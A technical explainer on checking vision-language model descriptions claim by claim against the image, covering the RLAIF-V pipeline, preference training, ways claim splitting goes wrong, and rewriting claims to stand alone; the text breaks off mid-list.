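# Checking Vision-Language Model Responses Claim by Claim Against the Image

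## Why descriptions are checked one claim at a time

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text. When a user asks for a detailed description of a photograph, the model usually writes several fluent sentences, some of which may be wrong. For example, they may mention a fence that is not there or put the dog on the wrong side of the sofa. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a statement that the image contradicts or does not support.

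Claim-by-claim checking can find these errors automatically. A language model splits the response into short factual statements, a vision-language model compares each statement with the image, and the verdicts add up to a score for the whole response. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) built an open version and used the scores to train models that hallucinate less.

### What goes wrong in a long description

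The survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a common three-part design for vision-language models. An image encoder turns the picture into numerical features, a connector maps those features into the input space of a language model, and the language model writes the response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on the image, the prompt and everything the model has written so far.

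Bai and colleagues sort hallucinations about objects into three types. A category error names something that is not in the picture, such as the "some benches and a fence" that the model adds in their example. An attribute error gives a real object a false property, such as calling blossoms pink when they are another colour. They also class wrong counts as attribute errors. A relation error gets the objects and their properties right but the connection between them wrong, such as saying that people are standing around a woman and watching her when the people are in the picture but are not doing that.

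Newer models make fewer such errors per sentence, but a long description gives them more chances to make one. In *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026), people checked about 104,000 machine-written sentences against their images and found errors in 6.5% of the sentences by GPT-5 and 26.6% of those by ShareGPT, an older captioning model. If errors were independent, a ten-sentence description at GPT-5's rate would still contain at least one error about half the time.

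In *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted errors in whole Gemini-3-Pro captions, which averaged over 200 words. Annotators found at least one hallucination in 26% of captions for nature photographs, 88% for film frames and 90% for posters. The 200 film captions contained 613 separate errors, about three each. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro were strong models from 2025 and their errors were not rare, though their successors may do better.

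Errors are also more common toward the end of a description. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) recorded how far into a response each object was mentioned. Hallucinated objects became markedly more frequent in the later parts of responses by LLaVA-1.5, a small open model from 2023.

### Training on pairs of responses

One way to reduce hallucination is to train a model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same image and prompt, with one marked as better. The model being trained, called the policy model, usually writes both. Yu and colleagues sample both responses from the same model with the same settings and change only the random seed, so that the responses are similar in style and differ mainly in accuracy.

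*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, the method that many projects use to train on such pairs. Earlier methods first fitted a separate reward model to the pairs and then used reinforcement learning to train the policy model toward high rewards. DPO needs neither step. It keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, and compares the two models by taking the ratio of each response's probability under the policy model to its probability under the reference model. Training raises this ratio for the preferred response and lowers it for the other. Pairs that the policy model currently ranks the wrong way round have the strongest effect, and one parameter, β, limits how far the policy model can move from the reference model.

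DPO does not check the marks. If someone marks the less accurate response as better, training moves the model toward the inaccuracy. The pairs also become outdated as the policy model changes during training, so Yu and colleagues collect new ones in each of four rounds, using 4,000 prompts a round. Having people mark responses at that volume is slow and expensive, so a model judges them instead.

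### Why one grade for a whole description is unreliable

Whole-response scoring marks a pair automatically by showing a vision-language model the image and one complete response, asking for a grade, and repeating this for the other response. Its main difficulty is that a long response is rarely true or false as a whole. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) studied the same difficulty in biographies written by language models. A ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 separate facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed facts that the source supported with facts that it did not. An all-or-nothing verdict doesn't record how much of a text is right. In one of the paper's illustrations, a text with two thirds of its facts right and a text with a tenth right both get zero.

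A response also contains material that cannot be checked against the image. Jing, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FAITHSCORE*, point out that answers to open questions combine description with analysis, such as a rationale that draws on common knowledge. Anyone who gives the whole response a single grade has to decide, without saying so, how much weight a plausible opinion or a well-organised paragraph should have relative to a wrong colour. Yu and colleagues similarly point out that when models act as graders, the number of statements and the structure of the text both make it harder for them to spot the wrong passage.

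There is some direct evidence that models grade poorly in this way. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) compared vision-language models with human judges and found good agreement when the models chose between two responses, but poor results when they assigned scores. More recently, Wang and colleagues gave models a whole caption and asked them to copy it out with tags around the wrong words. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of tagged words that were wrong with the share of wrong words that were tagged, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best score was 0.13 on real errors and 0.66 on errors that another model had planted. Marking exact words is harder than grading, so these figures do not measure grading itself. But a model that cannot find the errors in a caption has little basis for grading its accuracy.

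### The isolation experiment

None of this shows that splitting a response would help. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning*, tested that more directly. They asked LLaVA-NeXT, an open vision-language model, to describe a set of images in great detail. GPT-4 listed the objects that each caption mentioned, and human annotators marked every listed object as real or hallucinated. Lee and colleagues then compared four ways of giving each object a hallucination score:

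- Token confidence uses the probability that LLaVA-NeXT gave to the object's name while writing the caption. The lower the probability, the higher the hallucination score.
- Consistency has LLaVA-NeXT write 40 captions of the same image with random sampling. An object that turns up in few of them gets a high score.
- The third method looks for the object with an object detector, a separate vision model.
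- Isolation sets the caption aside and asks LLaVA-NeXT, with the image, "Is there a {} in the photo?", filling in the object's name. The less probable the answer "Yes", the higher the score.

The main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen hallucinated object gets a higher hallucination score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 50 and perfect separation gives 100. The second measure, FPR95, is the share of real objects that a method wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the hallucinated ones, so lower is better.

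| Method | AUROC | FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token confidence | 57.5 | 95.1 |
| Consistency over 40 captions | 73.5 | 75.6 |
| Object detector | 61.5 | 95.7 |
| Isolation | 81.4 | 71.7 |

Isolation did best on both measures, but catching nearly all the hallucinated objects with it would still mean discarding about seven in ten of the real ones.

An object's position in the caption also mattered. After about the 192nd token, roughly 140 words in, neither token confidence nor consistency could detect hallucinated objects, and errors are most frequent there. The breakdown by position covers only those two methods.

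Lee and colleagues hypothesize that this happens because the model relies more on the text it has already written, and less on the image, as the output grows. They cite two earlier studies in support. *Paying More Attention to Image* (2024) reports that the attention a model gives to the image declines as its response lengthens. It calls this "text inertia" and compares it to automatic completion from context. *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) examines how a model's earlier hallucinations affect what it generates afterwards. On this account, checking a claim in isolation works because it removes the misleading text. The same model that wrote that there is a lamp gives a low probability to there being one once the caption is removed.

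The experiment is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. Checking a claim in isolation removes the caption, but it also asks a different question than token confidence does. A low probability for "couch" during writing may only mean that "sofa" was about as likely, while a yes/no question doesn't make the model choose between synonyms. Asking the same yes/no question with the caption left in the prompt would separate the two effects, but the experiment didn't include that condition.

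The study by Zheng and colleagues supports the role of context but suggests that length has a less direct effect. They cropped images to roughly a third of their area, or added two sentences of description to the prompt and asked for further details. Either change made hallucinations appear earlier in the response. They interpret this to mean that a model runs out of things it can recognise, then invents details to keep the text complete and coherent without repeating itself. On this account, length matters mostly because a long response is more likely to reach that point.

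Zheng and colleagues also used five different prompts for each image and found that the same invented objects kept recurring. Objects that appeared in only one of the five responses made up only about 30% of the hallucinations. This would help explain why sampling 40 captions is an imperfect test, because a hallucination that recurs in most of the samples looks like a fact. If something in the image prompts the error, checking the claim without the rest of the caption may not remove it. Judging sentences separately also doesn't remove every effect of position. Saito and colleagues gave their detectors one sentence at a time, and the detectors still tended to label sentences from the start of a response as correct, whether or not they were.

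The most important limit is that Lee and colleagues tested only objects. Whether a lamp is in the picture is about the simplest question one can ask of an image, and the result may not hold for the lamp's colour, the number of lamps or what stands to the left of it. Errors of these kinds are common in recent captions. In the captions that Wang and colleagues annotated, mistakes about spatial relations dominated for film frames and posters, and misread text dominated for charts and screenshots. The experiment is therefore good evidence for splitting descriptions into separate claims about objects, but for other kinds of claim it is more a reason to try splitting than evidence that it works.

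### From biographies to training data

Claim-by-claim checking was in use before this evidence for it existed. Min and colleagues split machine-written biographies into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checked every fact against Wikipedia. A text's score was the share of its facts that Wikipedia supported, and ChatGPT scored 58%. They noted that the score doesn't account for what a text leaves out, so a model can raise it by writing less.

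Jing and colleagues applied the idea to images later in 2023. ChatGPT first picked out the descriptive parts of an answer, then broke them into facts about entities, relations, colours, counts and other matters. A visual entailment model then predicted whether the image supported each fact. Both projects used the results to measure models, not to change them.

Yu and colleagues (CVPR 2025) used the same procedure to create preference pairs, and training on them sharply reduced hallucination on several benchmarks. They used open models as judges, where earlier projects had paid for judgments from proprietary models such as GPT-4V. They argued that a single claim is simple enough for a weaker model to judge. Lee and colleagues, who used splitting to correct finished captions, remarked that earlier studies had not rigorously justified the need for it.

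The approach remains in use. *BalCapRL* (2026) splits captions into atomic assertions, checks them with a vision-language model and uses the results in reinforcement learning. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) has a model list the differences between a caption and a reference caption, then check each one against the image.

The RLAIF-V procedure has four steps. Suppose a response reads, "The clock on the station wall reads around 11:20, and two people wait beneath it. It feels like a quiet morning."

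1. Split. A language model, the splitter, breaks the response into atomic claims, each a short statement of one fact that someone could judge true or false on its own. It works from the text and never sees the image. Here it might return "The clock reads around 11:20" and "Two people are beneath the clock", and it should drop the remark about the quiet morning as an opinion.
2. Ask. The pipeline turns each claim into a yes/no question, such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?", and puts it to a vision-language model together with the image. This model is the verifier; Yu and colleagues call it the labeler.
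3. Score. The pipeline records the probability that the verifier answers "yes" and the probability that it answers "no". These two numbers are the claim score. If "no" is the more probable answer, the claim counts as rejected.
4. Combine. The pipeline counts the rejected claims in the response and puts a minus sign in front of the count, which gives the response score. If the verifier rejects the time on the clock and accepts the other claims, the response scores −1. Another response to the same image and prompt with no rejected claims scores 0, and becomes the preferred one when the two form a preference pair.

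## Splitting a response into claims

The verifier in RLAIF-V receives only the image and the questions made from the splitter's claims, not the response itself. Any error the splitter leaves out therefore goes unchecked, and any statement it adds can count against a response that never contained it.

### RLAIF-V's splitter

Yu and colleagues split responses with a short prompt that instructs a language model to extract the facts from a question-answer pair about an image, rewrite them as "self-contained sentences" and exclude "opinions or subjective statements". The user's question and the policy model's answer follow these instructions, and the language model returns the facts as a bulleted list. The prompt specifies the layout of the list but gives no example of a good split.

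Including the question helps with short answers. If a user asks what colour the man's jacket is and the policy model answers "Red", a verifier couldn't check that answer alone, but the splitter can use the question to write "The man's jacket is red." However, because the prompt asks for facts from both the question and the answer, the splitter may list facts that appear only in the question. If a user asks what the dog behind the fence is doing, it may list the fence as a fact even though the answer never mentions it. This probably does little harm, because both responses in a preference pair answer the same question and would tend to pick up the same extra claim.

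The prompt also doesn't specify how small a fact should be, so how finely a response is split depends on the model doing the splitting. For example, "A man in a red jacket is standing to the left of two bicycles" is a self-contained sentence with no opinion in it, so a model could return it whole and still follow the instructions.

Yu and colleagues wanted a small model for this work because it has to process every response. They used Llama 3 70B, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, to generate 2,000 examples of splitting responses into claims and 2,000 of turning claims into questions. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on both sets. On a machine with eight A100 graphics processors, collecting the examples took 1.2 hours and fine-tuning took half an hour. They give no error rate for the splitter in their account of this training. Since the small model was trained on the large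 one's output, it probably also has similar tendencies, including how finely it splits responses.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a photograph shows a man in a red jacket standing to the right of three bicycles. A clock on the brick wall behind them reads 11:20. A user asks for a description, and the policy model writes response A: "A man in a red jacket is standing to the left of two bicycles. A clock on the brick wall behind them reads about 11:20."

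A careful splitter could return seven claims:

1. There is a man.
2. The man is wearing a red jacket.
3. There are two bicycles.
4. The man is standing to the left of the bicycles.
5. There is a brick wall behind the man and the bicycles.
6. There is a clock on the brick wall.
7. The clock reads about 11:20.

Claims 3 and 4 are false, because there are three bicycles and the man is to their right. The other five are true. Claim 4 uses "the bicycles" instead of "two bicycles" so that the wrong count appears in only one claim. Claim 5 names the man and the bicycles where the response has "them", because the verifier receives each claim without the earlier sentences.

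### How small a claim should be

This list could be longer, since claim 5 contains a material (brick) as well as a position, and claim 4 contains a posture. Researchers agree that an atomic claim should contain one fact, but they differ on what counts as one fact.

Lee and colleagues define an atomic proposition as a statement that must be either true or false. Their example is "A house has a red roof and a chimney", which they split into one claim about the roof and one about the chimney. The definition doesn't require this split, because the original sentence is also either true or false. In practice, they let a language model do the splitting and accept results that don't strictly fit the definition.

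Jing and colleagues are more exact, giving annotators a rule for each of their five kinds of fact. An entity fact contains one entity, a relation fact breaks down into exactly two entities, and a colour, count or other attribute applies to one kind of entity. In a worked example from their prompt, a sentence about a red velvet couch with a cat lying on it becomes five facts: there is a couch, there is a cat, the cat is lying on the couch, the couch is red, and the couch is velvet. By these rules, claim 5 is not atomic because it relates a wall to both a man and some bicycles. It would become one claim about the wall and the man, another about the wall and the bicycles, and a third about the brick.

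In their text-only study *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) took a similar rule from the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who defined an atomic fact as a property of an individual or a relation between individuals. They split 21 sentences by hand so that each claim gave one property of one thing or one relation between two things, and used the results as examples in a prompt. They then compared this prompt with five other methods on biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 language models.

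On the same biographies, the study's own splitting prompt produced 42.3 claims per biography that the original sentences supported, while a prompt from an earlier project, WiCE, produced 20.0. The share of claims that Wikipedia supported also changed with the method. A count or percentage of false claims therefore depends partly on the splitter, and comparing two responses is fair only if the same splitter has processed both.

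Rewording the instruction had little effect. Two prompts with slightly different instructions but the same examples each produced about 32 supported claims per biography. Cutting the number of fixed examples from seven to one also changed little. Wanner and colleagues conclude that their prompt produced more claims because of its carefully split examples rather than its instruction. If that carries over to images, the 2,000 training examples from Llama 3 70B matter more to how RLAIF-V splits responses than the wording of its prompt does.

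### Opinions and guesses

RLAIF-V's splitter drops opinions and extracts facts in a single pass. Jing and colleagues dropped opinions in a separate step, which they call the recogniser. They split each answer at its punctuation marks and had ChatGPT label each piece as descriptive or analytical. For example, a remark that sidewalks are a common place for skateboarding counts as analytical.

Three people labelled 1,382 pieces from 180 answers to test the recogniser, with the majority label taken as correct. ChatGPT matched that label 90.7% of the time. LLaMA-7B, a small open model, matched it about 70% of the time, and giving it the surrounding text didn't help overall. Nearly half the pieces were analytical, so always guessing "descriptive" would have been right a little over half the time. ChatGPT came out in 2022 and LLaMA-7B in 2023, so current models would probably do better. The step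 matters more for answers to complex questions, which contained many analytical pieces, than for detailed descriptions, which contained few.

Guesses are harder to classify than opinions. In one of Jing and colleagues' examples, an answer mentions "a white bird, which is likely a swan". They treat "a white bird" as description and "likely a swan" as analysis, so their method doesn't check whether the bird is a swan and would miss the error if it were a goose.

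*IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) treats hedges the opposite way. Its splitting prompt tells the model to delete words such as "possibly" or "appears to" and restate the claim as a direct assertion. "Likely a swan" becomes "The bird is a swan", which a verifier can reject. This makes sense for a system that filters doubtful claims out of finished responses, because a wrong guess is worth removing however cautiously the model phrased it. It is more questionable for preference training, where a response that guesses would score the same as one that asserts, and the policy model would have no reason to express doubt. RLAIF-V's prompt doesn't mention hedges, so its splitter might keep them, delete them or discard the whole statement as subjective.

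Atabuzzaman and colleagues' prompt also leaves out evaluative claims, such as a remark that a scene is dynamic. Two of their examples, whose claims apparently come from an earlier dataset and not from this prompt, show what happens when such claims stay in. In one, a group of baseball players is said to show "camaraderie and teamwork", and in the other, a dinner table is said to have a "cozy and inviting atmosphere". The camaraderie is labelled non-factual and the cosiness factual, but it's hard to see what in either image would determine the label.

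Some non-descriptive claims may still be worth keeping. *Painting with Words* (Ye, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduces DCScore, a caption metric in which GPT-4o flags each claim as directly descriptive or not and then verifies both kinds. Over 500 captions, the metric's correlation with human ratings was 0.66 with the non-descriptive claims and 0.62 without them. The gain is small, but it suggests that readers mind wrong inferences about a scene, and discarding all non-descriptive claims would miss some real errors.

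### Rewriting and copying

Ye and colleagues also built FeedQuill, which makes preference data in much the same way as RLAIF-V. Its language model goes through a response sentence by sentence and rewrites each one as statements that a verifier can check separately. RLAIF-V's prompt takes a question-answer pair as input and also asks for rewritten statements, but it covers the whole answer at once, without an instruction to go sentence by sentence. Ye and colleagues describe RLAIF-V as producing question-answer pairs, which doesn't match the prompt, and say it may miss details as a result. Working in smaller steps may well reduce omissions, but neither paper tests this directly.

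The DCScore prompt also asks the model to give each main object an identifier, so that two cats become "cat1" and "cat2" and each attribute stays with the right cat. Without some way to tell the cats apart, a correct description of both can be split into "The cat is black" and "The cat is white."

All these methods let the splitter rephrase, and a language model that rephrases a sentence may also correct it. HallDetect, a text-only system from *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026), compares summaries and answers with a source document. To try to prevent such corrections, its prompt tells the splitter to copy each claim exactly as it appears, even if it seems implausible or contradictory, and not to use outside knowledge.

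The same risk exists with images. If a response says a horse has five legs, a splitter that can't see the image might change "five" to "four" because horses normally have four legs. The verifier will then probably accept the claim, and the hallucination will go undetected. The splitter could also turn a correct description of a three-legged dog into a false claim that the dog has four legs.

Copying also has drawbacks. A splitter can't reproduce a sentence word for word and also replace "them" with the things it refers to, and Oukelmoun and colleagues name such lost references as their main bottleneck. Copied claims also tend to stay compound. In their worked example, a single claim covers a council's approval of a plan, the plan's cost and its purpose. HallDetect also extracts at most ten claims per response. The answers in Jing and colleagues' human evaluation contained 11.3 facts on average,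 so the same cap would leave out part of a typical image description. Oukelmoun and colleagues don't compare copying with rewriting, so their work doesn't show how often silent correction happens in practice.

### How splits go wrong

Response A can illustrate the main types of splitting error. For the last row, suppose it had also described the man as "possibly waiting for a friend".

| Error | What the splitter does with response A | Likely effect |
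| --- | --- | --- |
| Omitted claim | Returns no claim about the man's position | The false "left of" goes unchecked |
| Added or altered content | Adds "The man owns the bicycles" | The response can lose points for something it didn't state |
| Claim still compound | Returns the first sentence whole | Two errors lead to one rejection, or to none |
| Over-splitting | Adds "Something is red" | The list grows without testing anything useful |
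| Duplicate | Returns "There are two bicycles" and "Two bicycles are visible" | One wrong count leads to two rejections |
| Guess turned into an assertion | Writes "The man is waiting for a friend" | The verifier judges a guess as if it were a firm statement |

In four projects, people checked splits by hand. Jing and colleagues used ChatGPT to split 100 samples from their answers about images. The other three projects worked only with text. *VetScore* (2026) evaluates long answers to veterinary questions. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) covers biographies and articles on science and geography. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) checks biomedical answers, which it splits with a small "student" model. A dash in the table means the project gives no figure for that error.

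| Project | Sample | Omitted | Added or altered | Still compound | Other problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jing and colleagues (images) | Facts from 100 samples | – | 2% of facts | – | – |
| *VetScore* (text only) | 120 segments | 0 | 5 segments | 3 segments | 2 with unresolved references, 1 uninformative |
| *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (text only) | 410 claims from 15 responses | 3 claims | 1 claim | – | 13 claims that needed context |
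| *MedRAGChecker* (text only) | 50 sets of claims | – | 3 sets | 8 sets | 12 over-split sets |

The rows use different units, so their rates are not directly comparable. A set of claims has many more chances to contain an error than a single claim. Still, *MedRAGChecker* is probably the closest match to RLAIF-V, because both rely on a small model that learned the task from a larger one. The splitter in *MedRAGChecker* made mistakes fairly often.

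**Added content** is rare in any single claim but more likely to appear somewhere in a long response. At Jing and colleagues' rate of 2%, and if errors were independent, a response with eleven claims would contain an invented one about a fifth of the time. Their prompt may cause some of these errors. One of its worked examples is a caption about motorcyclists outside "a Polish gathering spot for women". The answer supplied with it includes the fact "The woman is in a spot", although the caption doesn't place any woman there.

 

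Text-only studies describe the same problem. In *MedRAGChecker*, an answer mentioned ACE inhibitors, a type of blood-pressure drug, and the splitter added that they "are preferred over" another type for diabetic patients. *SUCEA* (2025), which presents a fact-checking system, used GPT-4o mini to edit claims and found that the model sometimes inserted its own knowledge despite instructions not to. How often splitters add unsupported content depends heavily on the method. In Wanner and colleagues' comparison, their own prompt produced an average of 43.5 claims per biography, of which 1.2, or about 3%, were not supported by the original sentences. A method that started from a grammatical parse had a rate of 14% and produced claims such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree."

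The table shows even fewer omissions, but the count depends on how thoroughly the checkers look for them. Wanner and colleagues wrote their own exhaustive splits of two sentences, and every method they tested missed some of the claims. In the dinner-table example in *IntroConformal*, the image description mentions olives, meat, a wine glass, cups, a fork, a knife, two bowls and a bottle, but the six claims cover only the olives, the wine glass and the cups. In the baseball example, the description places one bat in the middle of the group, one on the right and one on the left, but the claims omit all three positions.

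Compound claims cause trouble when they are only partly true. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), another text-only study, reports that its system tended to accept statements with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them. *MedRAGChecker* treats under-splitting as fairly harmless because a checker can still verify a merged claim if every part of it is true. That is correct, but the purpose of checking is to find false claims, and a checker may miss a false claim that is merged with true ones.

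Repairing a claim can make it compound again. In the text-only system *CREDENCE* (2026), a language model often restored missing context with a relative clause. Doing the same in response A would turn claim 7 into "The clock, which is on the brick wall, reads about 11:20." The new sentence is clearer on its own, but it contains two claims.

Over-splitting was the most common error in *MedRAGChecker*, whose splitter often turned one fact into two or more redundant claims. The paper calls this benign because it didn't affect the answer-level results. It can do more harm in RLAIF-V, which counts rejected claims and so can count the same mistake twice. Very small claims can also be useless. *SUCEA* found fragments with too little information to retrieve relevant evidence. The equivalent for images is a claim that would be true of almost any photograph.

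A splitter can list the same information more than once. In an example from Jing and colleagues, ChatGPT split a sentence about two black suitcases and listed "There are two suitcases" twice. Wanner and colleagues found a less obvious form of duplication, in which each new claim repeats an earlier one and adds a detail. If a splitter returned "There are two bicycles" and then "A man is standing near two bicycles", an error in the count would affect both claims.

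Software can look for duplicates by measuring how similar two claims are, but similar wording doesn't guarantee the same meaning. *CREDENCE* flags pairs with a similarity of at least 0.92, yet "John Smith chaired the committee" and "John Smith approved the resolution" can reach about 0.94 even though they are different facts. Claims about an image could easily have the same problem, since "The man is left of the bicycles" and "The man is left of the bench" differ by only one word.

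None of the four hand checks counts guesses that became assertions. The closest figure comes from *VetScore*, where the largest group of errors in the sample was five segments whose meaning shifted slightly.

### How much the errors matter

*VetScore* estimated the effect of bad splits by correcting them by hand and rerunning the rest of the pipeline. The combined score changed by an average of 0.07 for the faulty segments and 0.006 over all 120 segments, so the errors had little effect for that splitter and for text.

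Jing and colleagues' results for images suggest a larger effect. They calculated their score from ChatGPT's facts, then again after annotators had corrected those facts. With LLaVA-1.5 as the verifier, the correlation with human judgment rose from 0.48 to 0.58. With OFA-EM, a weaker verifier, it stayed at about 0.32. This fits the idea that splitting errors matter more when the verifier is good enough to benefit from correctly split claims. However, the human judgments were also based on the corrected facts, which explains some of the rise. The comparison also doesn't separate splitting mistakes from the recogniser's mistakes.

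Two checks can catch some errors before the claims reach the verifier. Wanner and colleagues recommend asking a language model whether the original sentence supports each claim, and dropping the claims that fail. In response A, this would remove "The man owns the bicycles" but keep "There are two bicycles", which is false but was stated in the response. This check would not detect a missing claim. *DecMetrics* (2025) addresses that with a measure called completeness, a model's estimate of the probability that the claims together support the original text. If no claim mentioned where the man was standing, this probability should fall. Neither check needs the image, so both could run between RLAIF-V's splitting step and its questions to the verifier.

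## Claims that change meaning when separated from their context

A claim can repeat the response faithfully but mean something different by itself, and checks that compare claims with the response can't detect this. The verifier doesn't receive the previous sentence, the user's request or any other context that made clear what the statement was about.

Most of the examples below use one invented photograph. Two men stand on a pavement outside a travel agency. The man on the left wears a hat and carries a newspaper, and the man on the right is bareheaded and holds a small dog. A blue car stands at the kerb behind them, and there is no motorcycle in the picture. A poster of a beach with palm trees hangs in the shop window.

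### What the surrounding text supplied

Splitting a response into claims can make it unclear whom a pronoun refers to. Suppose a response reads, "A man in a hat stands next to another man. He is carrying a newspaper." If the splitter returns "He is carrying a newspaper", the claim doesn't specify which man the verifier should check. Changing "He" to "The man" doesn't help, because the claim is true of one man and false of the other. "The second man" doesn't help either if "second" refers only to the order in which the response mentions them.

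"The motorcycle is blue" presupposes that there is a motorcycle. If the photograph shows a blue car and no motorcycle, neither "yes" nor "no" is clearly the right answer, and a verifier might say "yes" because of the car. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives real cases from checking generated images against prompts. In one, a model answered that there was no car in the picture, then answered that the car was playing soccer.

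**Joint satisfaction.** A response says, "A man in a hat is holding a dog." That is false, but the splitter may turn it into "A man is wearing a hat" and "A man is holding a dog", which are both true because of different men. In logical notation, where ∃x means "there is an x such that", the response states

∃x (Man(x) ∧ WearsHat(x) ∧ HoldsDog(x))

and the two claims together state only

∃x (Man(x) ∧ WearsHat(x)) ∧ ∃y (Man(y) ∧ HoldsDog(y)).

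The first formula implies the second, but not the other way round. Even a perfect verifier would accept both claims, so a better verifier wouldn't solve this problem.

Whether a claim is correct can depend on what the user asked for and what kind of text the response is. If the user asks what the street would look like in the rain, "The pavement is wet" is a reasonable part of the answer, but it is false as a claim about a photograph of a dry street. If the user asks for a story, the response can say that the man with the dog has just come home from sea without claiming that the photograph shows this. A picture within the photograph, such as a poster, causes a similar problem. "There are palm trees" may be true of the poster and false of the street, and the verifier can't tell from the claim alone which one the response was describing.

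The response may say that the street is in Lisbon, that the man with the dog is called Rui, or that the two men have just argued. These claims may all be true, but nothing in the photograph confirms or refutes them.

### Rewriting claims to stand alone

The usual remedy for lost reference is to have the splitter rewrite each claim. For "He is carrying a newspaper", this takes four steps:

1. Find the words that depend on earlier text. Here that is "He".
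2. Work out from the response what they refer to, which is the man in the hat.
3. Choose a detail that separates him from the other people in the response.
4. Put that detail into the claim and leave out everything else: "The man in the hat is carrying a newspaper."

The RLAIF-V prompt requires all of this with the phrase "self-contained sentences". The splitter has to make each claim self-contained because the next step, which turns claims into questions, can't restore missing context. The prompt for that step includes only the claims and tells the language model not to add content. Atabuzzaman and colleagues use a more specific prompt, which requires "all referents resolved", rules out pronouns such as "it" and "they", and forbids added inferences. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) require claims to be "grammatically self-contained" in *OmniHallu*, a system for detecting hallucinations in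 text, images, video and audio.

A claim can be a complete sentence without pronouns and still be ambiguous. "The man is carrying a newspaper" could refer to either man in the photograph, and the verifier has no way to determine which. Because the splitter doesn't receive the image, it can check that a description fits only one person in the response, but not that it fits only one person in the photograph. If the response mentions just one man, nothing in the text indicates that the claim needs to include the hat.

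Even a successful rewrite can make a claim depend on an extra detail. "The man in the hat is carrying a newspaper" depends on the hat as well as the newspaper. If the man is wearing a hood, the verifier may reject the claim even though he is carrying a newspaper, and the rejection doesn't indicate which part was wrong. If the list also contains "The man is wearing a hat", one mistake about his clothing can produce two rejections.

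### How much context to add

Gunjal and Durrett (2024) studied this trade-off in text in *Molecular Facts*. They argue that atomic facts can be too small to check, and propose "molecular" facts, which must keep their original meaning when read alone while adding as little information as possible.

Gunjal and Durrett give the example of a claim that begins "She was a medallist". Replacing "She" with "Ann Jansson" isn't enough because other people share the name, so the claim needs "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer". Adding her date of birth and club would go too far, since many documents about her don't include them. Gunjal and Durrett define the best rewrite as the one that the largest number of documents would fully support, among all rewrites that stand alone.

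The method uses two prompts to GPT-4 Turbo. The first instructs the model to identify the claim's main subject, check whether several things share that name, and pick a type of detail that would tell them apart, such as profession or location. The second instructs it to rewrite the claim to include that detail.

One experiment measured the harm from added context on 812 claims from ChatGPT answers, using two rewriting prompts. One prompt, called Simple, leaves the model fairly free to add information, while the other, from an earlier fact-checking system called SAFE, is more restrictive. The experiment focused on rewrites that added a fact. For example, "The album was released in 2018" became "The 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album was released in 2018." A language model then wrote an evidence article that supported the release date but didn't mention that the album was a compilation.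 If an automatic checker accepted the original claim and rejected the rewrite, the added context had caused the rejection.

This happened for 13.4% of the claims with Simple and 3.9% with SAFE. Some of the additions were needed to make the claim clear, so Gunjal and Durrett checked these cases by hand and judged that the rewrite had added too much in 9.6% of all claims with Simple and 1.7% with SAFE. The image answers that Jing and colleagues studied had about 11 facts each. If the rates carried over, a typical answer would contain about one such claim with Simple, and one answer in five would contain one with SAFE. These claims are not necessarily wrong, because the added fact does harm only when the evidence doesn't support it.

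A second experiment measured the benefit on 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else, such as Dick Hanley the swimmer and Dick Hanley the footballer. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and was based on the right person's Wikipedia page.

| Version of the claim | Accuracy, all claims | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Average words |
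| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic, no added context | 68.7% | 77.5% | 22.4% | 7.6 |
| Simple | 76.2% | 84.3% | 33.6% | 15.6 |
| SAFE | 73.4% | 81.3% | 31.9% | 9.9 |
| Molecular | 74.7% | 81.5% | 38.8% | 15.0 |

Every kind of rewriting helped. The molecular version did best on unsupported claims, the ones a hallucination check needs to catch, but still got more than 60% of them wrong. Accuracy doesn't penalise unnecessary detail. In a hand check of 25 claims, 52% of the molecular rewrites were clear without adding too much, compared with 24% for SAFE and 16% for Simple. SAFE left 76% of the claims ambiguous by adding too little, while Simple mostly added too much. These percentages are rough because the sample was so small.

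The criteria only partly apply to images. The image is the only evidence for a description, so there is no set of supporting documents to maximise. The closest equivalent is probably to choose details that are easy to see and that the response is likely to have right. For example, "the man in the hat" is a safer label than "the man with the wedding ring". Ambiguity is also harder to detect. General knowledge may be enough for GPT-4 Turbo to recognise that there are two Dick Hanleys, but a splitter cannot use it to work out how many men are in a photograph.

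### Questions that depend on other questions

Rewriting a claim to be more specific doesn't remove its presuppositions. "The motorcycle behind the man in the hat is blue" is still not clearly true or false if there is no motorcycle. Cho and colleagues deal with this by recording which questions depend on the answers to others.

Their method tests image generators, so it treats the prompt as correct and the image as suspect. RLAIF-V does the reverse, but the questions have the same form. A language model works in three steps:

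1. It lists the facts in the prompt as short records. An entity record names one thing, an attribute record pairs a property with a thing, and a relation record links two things. There is also a type for properties of the whole image, such as bright lighting.
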